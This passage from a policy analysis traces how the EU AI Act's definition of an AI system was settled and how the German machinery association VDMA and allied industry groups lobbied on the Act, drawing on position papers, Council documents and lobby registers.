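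The institutions had still not agreed on the definition on 26 September 2023, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act* (2023). By 24 November, the Council of the European Union had listed twelve topics for political agreement at the fifth trilogue, and the definition was not among them. Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that the December deal based the definition on the OECD's. The OECD had revised its definition that November, and the final Article 3(1) follows the revised version closely.

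The final article restores the requirement to infer, which Parliament had left out. It also provides that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a model that does not learn in operation can still be AI. German industry had wanted learning in operation to be the test for the whole Act, but that test remained only in the machinery law's certification rules.

Recital 12 of the final Act excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It lists machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that enable inference, but does not mention statistics. In January 2024 the German AI association, KI Bundesverband (2024), criticised the definition but also asked whether it would do greater damage if the Act failed.

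### Both cases under the final law

"AI system" is probably the most important term in the Act because it largely determines which companies have duties, as CMS's *„KI-Systeme“ i.S.d. KI-Verordnung* explains. In February 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on the definition, which only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret authoritatively. Under the guidelines, an AI system must be able to infer, and several kinds of software are excluded, including basic data processing and simple prediction systems.

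The gate controller is not an AI system under these rules because it only executes a program that an engineer wrote in full. The classification depends on the program, so loading a trained neural network onto the same controller can make it an AI system. Expert systems are less clear. People write all their rules, which suggests that the exclusion applies, but an inference engine can combine those rules into conclusions that nobody wrote. Under the guidelines, such systems can be AI.

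The control chart is also outside the definition. The guidelines exclude software intended solely for descriptive analysis, hypothesis testing and visualisation, and a control chart does little else. The software does take its mean and standard deviation from data, much as a trained model takes its parameters, but the Commission excludes some systems that infer only in a narrow way because they have little capacity to analyse patterns or adjust their output.

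It remains unclear how much capacity makes software AI. The easy cases are a chart of one diameter, which is not AI, and a neural network that detects anomalies in a pump, which is. Statistical software that monitors twenty sensors together falls between them. Other industries have similar difficulties. *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act*, a position paper from the German Banking Industry Committee, deals only with the definition.

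The uncertainty matters to machine builders mainly where software performs a safety function. Under the omnibus's narrower definition of a safety component, software that only monitors quality would not become high-risk by that route even if a court decided it was AI.

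## How did the VDMA lobby in Brussels and Berlin?

The VDMA published little about the AI Act between 2021 and 2023. It issued a factsheet, its robotics arm joined a call for amendments, and its managing director later urged negotiators to finish the law. Larger federations published most of the detailed demands. The association also worked out of public view. VDMA's *Unique. Business Report October 2020* (2024) describes the association as lobbying for its members "both in front of and behind the scenes".

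### The public record

The VDMA was quietest in the middle of the process, when the Council and Parliament were settling their positions.

| Stage | The VDMA's own statements | Statements by allied associations |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions to the proposal, 2021 | Factsheet, 1 September; joint call by VDMA Robotics + Automation, 8 December | ZVEI's paper, August; EUnited Robotics, co-signatory of the December call |
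| Council talks, to December 2022 | None known | Orgalim's amendments, March 2022 |
| Parliament's position, to June 2023 | None known | Joint paper on NLF principles, February 2023 |
| Trilogue, June to December 2023 | Thilo Brodtmann's appeal, probably late 2023 | BDI and BDA, July; BDI alone, September |

The factsheet came almost four weeks after the deadline of the Commission's public consultation, and too late for the member states' first talks on machinery. Moritz lists six meetings of the Council's working party between 26 April and 16 July, the first only five days after the proposal. If the VDMA influenced these talks, it did so through direct contacts, such as those of its European Office.

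The robotics associations timed their December call better, at least for Parliament, which was still working on the machinery law.

### Allies in Brussels

In February 2023, while Parliament was still working on its position, twelve European industry associations published a joint paper on the principles of the New Legislative Framework (NLF). Orgalim signed it, as did EUnited, which represents suppliers of machinery and equipment, but the VDMA did not sign in its own name.

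Besides a narrower high-risk class, the signatories wanted companies to be able to build the AI requirements into their existing quality and risk management systems. They also wanted harmonised standards to take priority over common specifications, which are technical requirements that the Commission can write itself. They thought the Commission should use these only as a temporary fallback. They also asked lawmakers to treat products as high-risk only if they needed third-party assessment, but this would have changed little because Article 6(1) already contained that condition.

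Their proposal on contracts mattered more to machine builders. If the builder of the robot cell bought the vision system from a software firm and sold it under its own name, the draft would have made the builder responsible for technical documentation that only the software firm could write. The signatories wanted the two companies to be free to divide such duties by contract. However, a small machine builder may not be able to impose terms on a large software supplier. BDI later recognised this imbalance and wanted protection against unfair contract terms for larger companies as well as small ones.

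It is unclear how far the joint paper represented the VDMA. Patrick Schwarzkopf held roles at both VDMA Robotics + Automation and EUnited Robotics, but that does not make the VDMA responsible for everything EUnited signed. The link through Orgalim is stronger. Orgalim (2024) lists both the VDMA and EUnited as members in June 2024, sixteen months after the joint paper, so the VDMA was probably a member in 2023 too. Orgalim's members also included ZVEI, Siemens and Amazon, so its positions were probably compromises between machine builders and other industries.

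BusinessEurope, CECIMO and twelve other associations made a broader appeal to Parliament in the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act*. They urged MEPs to take more time over their position and to avoid obligations that overlapped with existing law. The VDMA did not sign this statement either. It was connected to BusinessEurope through BDI, a member of the confederation.

### BDI's demands in the trilogue

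The VDMA declared only one membership, in BDI, in its German lobby register entry of August 2024 (Lobbyregister, *Verband Deutscher Maschinen- und Anlagenbau e.V. (VDMA e.V.)*, 2024). It very probably belonged to BDI in 2023 too, so BDI's papers are the best guide to what the VDMA's allies wanted from the final negotiations.

In July 2023 BDI and BDA published nine demands. They wanted manufacturers to certify their own high-risk systems, with third-party certification only for especially risky uses in particular sectors. The robotics associations had requested something close to this in December 2021. BDI and BDA argued that compulsory outside assessment cost money, delayed innovation and hardly reduced risk further. They also expected notified bodies to build up expertise too slowly, which could create a long backlog. The warning about a backlog was reasonable, since notified bodies had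 little experience with AI, but BDI and BDA offered no evidence that outside assessment hardly reduces risk.

They also wanted to extend the transition period from 24 to 36 months. For high-risk products under the laws in Annex II, which included machinery, they suggested 48 months. The extra year would have given machine builders more time to wait for harmonised standards.

BDI was more selective when it wrote alone in September. It assumed that only points already raised by Parliament, the Council or the Commission could still make it into the Act. So in *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* it went through the Act article by article and said which text it preferred. It did not repeat the demand for self-certification. It called 36 months the "absolute minimum" for the transition and opposed a Parliament amendment to Article 8 that it expected to create more overlap with NLF laws.

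On human oversight, BDI preferred Parliament's or the Council's text to the Commission's. It warned that a strict duty could amount to a ban on highly automated systems, because some processes are too fast for a person to supervise and intervention can be dangerous. For example, no operator could review the decision of the robot's vision system in the fraction of a second before the arm has to stop. Parliament's text addressed this by adapting oversight to the context and the level of automation.

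Many of these changes would have helped machine builders, but BDI did not prioritize their main concern, the overlap with machinery law. When it asked for separate treatment of industries that were already tightly regulated, it gave medical devices and aviation as examples. In July, BDI and BDA had named transport and medical devices. BDI did not ask for such treatment for machinery in either paper.

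### The ministries in Berlin

A German association can try to influence the Council's position by persuading ministries at home. In the government that took office in December 2021, the economics and justice ministries shared the lead on the AI Act. The labour ministry, which is responsible for occupational safety, dealt with machinery law.

According to Moritz, the labour ministry's advisory circle on machinery first met in December 2019, sixteen months before the Commission's proposal. The ministry sent the Commission written statements in September and December 2020, and held separate talks with the Commission and individual member states.

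The circle influenced at least one detail of the proposal. The Commission wanted the openings through which people enter a machine to be large enough for rescue equipment, and Moritz traces this requirement to a comment that the standardisation commission KAN made in the circle. The VDMA would have been an obvious member, but Moritz does not name the participants, so it is unclear whether the association took part.

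Even if it did, the ministry had not adopted the VDMA's overall view by July 2021. Moritz's slides present the new machinery law as an opportunity to improve safety in areas such as AI and cybersecurity, and the simultaneous publication of the two proposals as a chance to coordinate them as well as possible. The VDMA's factsheet two months later was less favourable.

### Germany's comments to the Council

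In September 2022, Germany commented in writing on a compromise text for the AI Act. The government described its comments as preliminary. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a restricted working paper, reproduces them.

The compromise text already contained the recital that excluded software following only human-written rules from the definition of AI. Germany neither proposed this exclusion in its comments nor objected to it.

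The German government edited recital 6b, which gave examples of logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Its version appears to end the list after "inference and deductive engines", which would have removed symbolic reasoning, expert systems, and search and optimisation methods. The government called its changes editorial, but also wanted to avoid misunderstandings from listing processes that European or national law already regulated.

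That reason resembles the VDMA's argument that existing law was enough. However, the VDMA had made no demand about the definition of AI. Orgalim had, but its demand went much further than Germany's shorter list, under which an expert system could still have counted as AI.

The passage that comes closest to addressing machines is recital 5a, under which the AI Act would apply "without prejudice" to product safety law and would complement it. The VDMA saw little need for such a complement. Germany left the reference to product safety unchanged and asked only for a mention of national data protection rules. This does not establish what the government thought about high-risk AI in machines, which Article 6 covers. Its most prominent reservation concerned biometric identification, which it was still discussing internally.

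A close match between the government's comments and the VDMA's demands would not prove influence, because officials may have reached the same conclusion on their own or heard it from another association. A VDMA letter sent before the deadline of 2 September 2022, together with the ministries' successive drafts, would be better evidence. If an unusual edit appeared first in the letter and then in the government's text, that would strongly suggest it came from the VDMA. Meeting minutes would also help, as would an official's own account, such as the one Moritz gives of the rescue openings. Anyone can request such documents under Germany's Freedom of Information Act, but ministries may refuse if disclosure would harm international negotiations.

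### The appeal for a deal

In November 2023 Germany, France and Italy rejected comprehensive rules for foundation models and called for self-regulation through a code of conduct. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) warned that this reversal could endanger the whole Act. The Commission responded with a compromise that kept stricter requirements for more powerful models but weakened the rules overall.

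Brodtmann's appeal probably dates from these weeks. Leuze Verlag dates its report to January 2020, which can't be right because Brodtmann refers to the dispute over GPT-4 and similar models. He called for the Act to be passed now, and warned that a delay or failure would prolong uncertainty and could leave Europe behind. He said the Commission's draft had improved in many ways and was now an acceptable compromise. He doubted that further talks, or a new proposal after the European elections, would produce anything better. Like BDI, he wanted companies to have more time to implement the law, but he did not say how many months.

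If Parliament and the governments could not agree on general-purpose AI, Brodtmann wanted them to leave it out of the Act and rely on self-regulation, such as a code of conduct. The three governments proposed nearly the same solution, but they wanted self-regulation for its own sake, while Brodtmann offered it as a way to save the rest of the law. Taylor Wessing attributes the governments' resistance to pressure from their domestic AI companies. That is more plausible than pressure from machine builders, who mostly use foundation models rather than develop them.

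The VDMA's position had changed considerably from "less would be more". One likely reason is that the Machinery Regulation had by then narrowed third-party certification, and with it the AI Act's high-risk class for machines, so the VDMA had less to lose from a quick agreement.

### The lobby registers

The Bundestag's lobby register, which covers lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government, contains little about the years of negotiation. The VDMA first registered on 22 February 2022, ten months after the Commission's proposal. Its entry was six pages long in October 2022 and seven in July 2023. By August 2024 it had grown to 27 pages, mainly because a reform that took effect in March 2024 required organisations to list the legislation they try to influence and their main written statements.

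The VDMA listed its lobbying on the AI Act on 27 June 2024, the day of its annual update. That date does not show when the lobbying began, since the VDMA also lists earlier work, such as its efforts to exempt machinery from Germany's law on electrical equipment, which it dates to September and October 2023.

On 29 June 2026, the Bundestag's lobby register listed one VDMA statement on the AI Act, a six-page paper sent to members of the Bundestag on 13 March 2025. By then the political agreement on the act was 15 months old, so the paper can't have influenced it. According to the register, the VDMA updated its entry again on 30 June, probably to add its position on the AI omnibus.

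In Germany's lobby register, the VDMA declared about €4.3 million in lobbying costs for 2023, slightly less than in 2021. Its 103 named lobbyists included Brodtmann, Oetter, Peters and Schwarzkopf, who all had a public role in its work on AI. The VDMA also declared regular meetings with politicians and their staff, and seats on national and European bodies that help to draft laws, but it did not name the politicians or the bodies.

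The VDMA has a separate entry in the EU Transparency Register for its work in Brussels, under the number 9765362691-45, which appears on its letters. During the negotiations, the Commission published records of the meetings that commissioners, their advisers and directors-general held with lobbyists. Parliament had required its lead negotiators to publish theirs since 2019. Such records usually give the date and subject of a meeting, but not what a lobbyist asked for. The Commission's rules at the time did not require more junior officials, who do much of the drafting, to publish their meetings.
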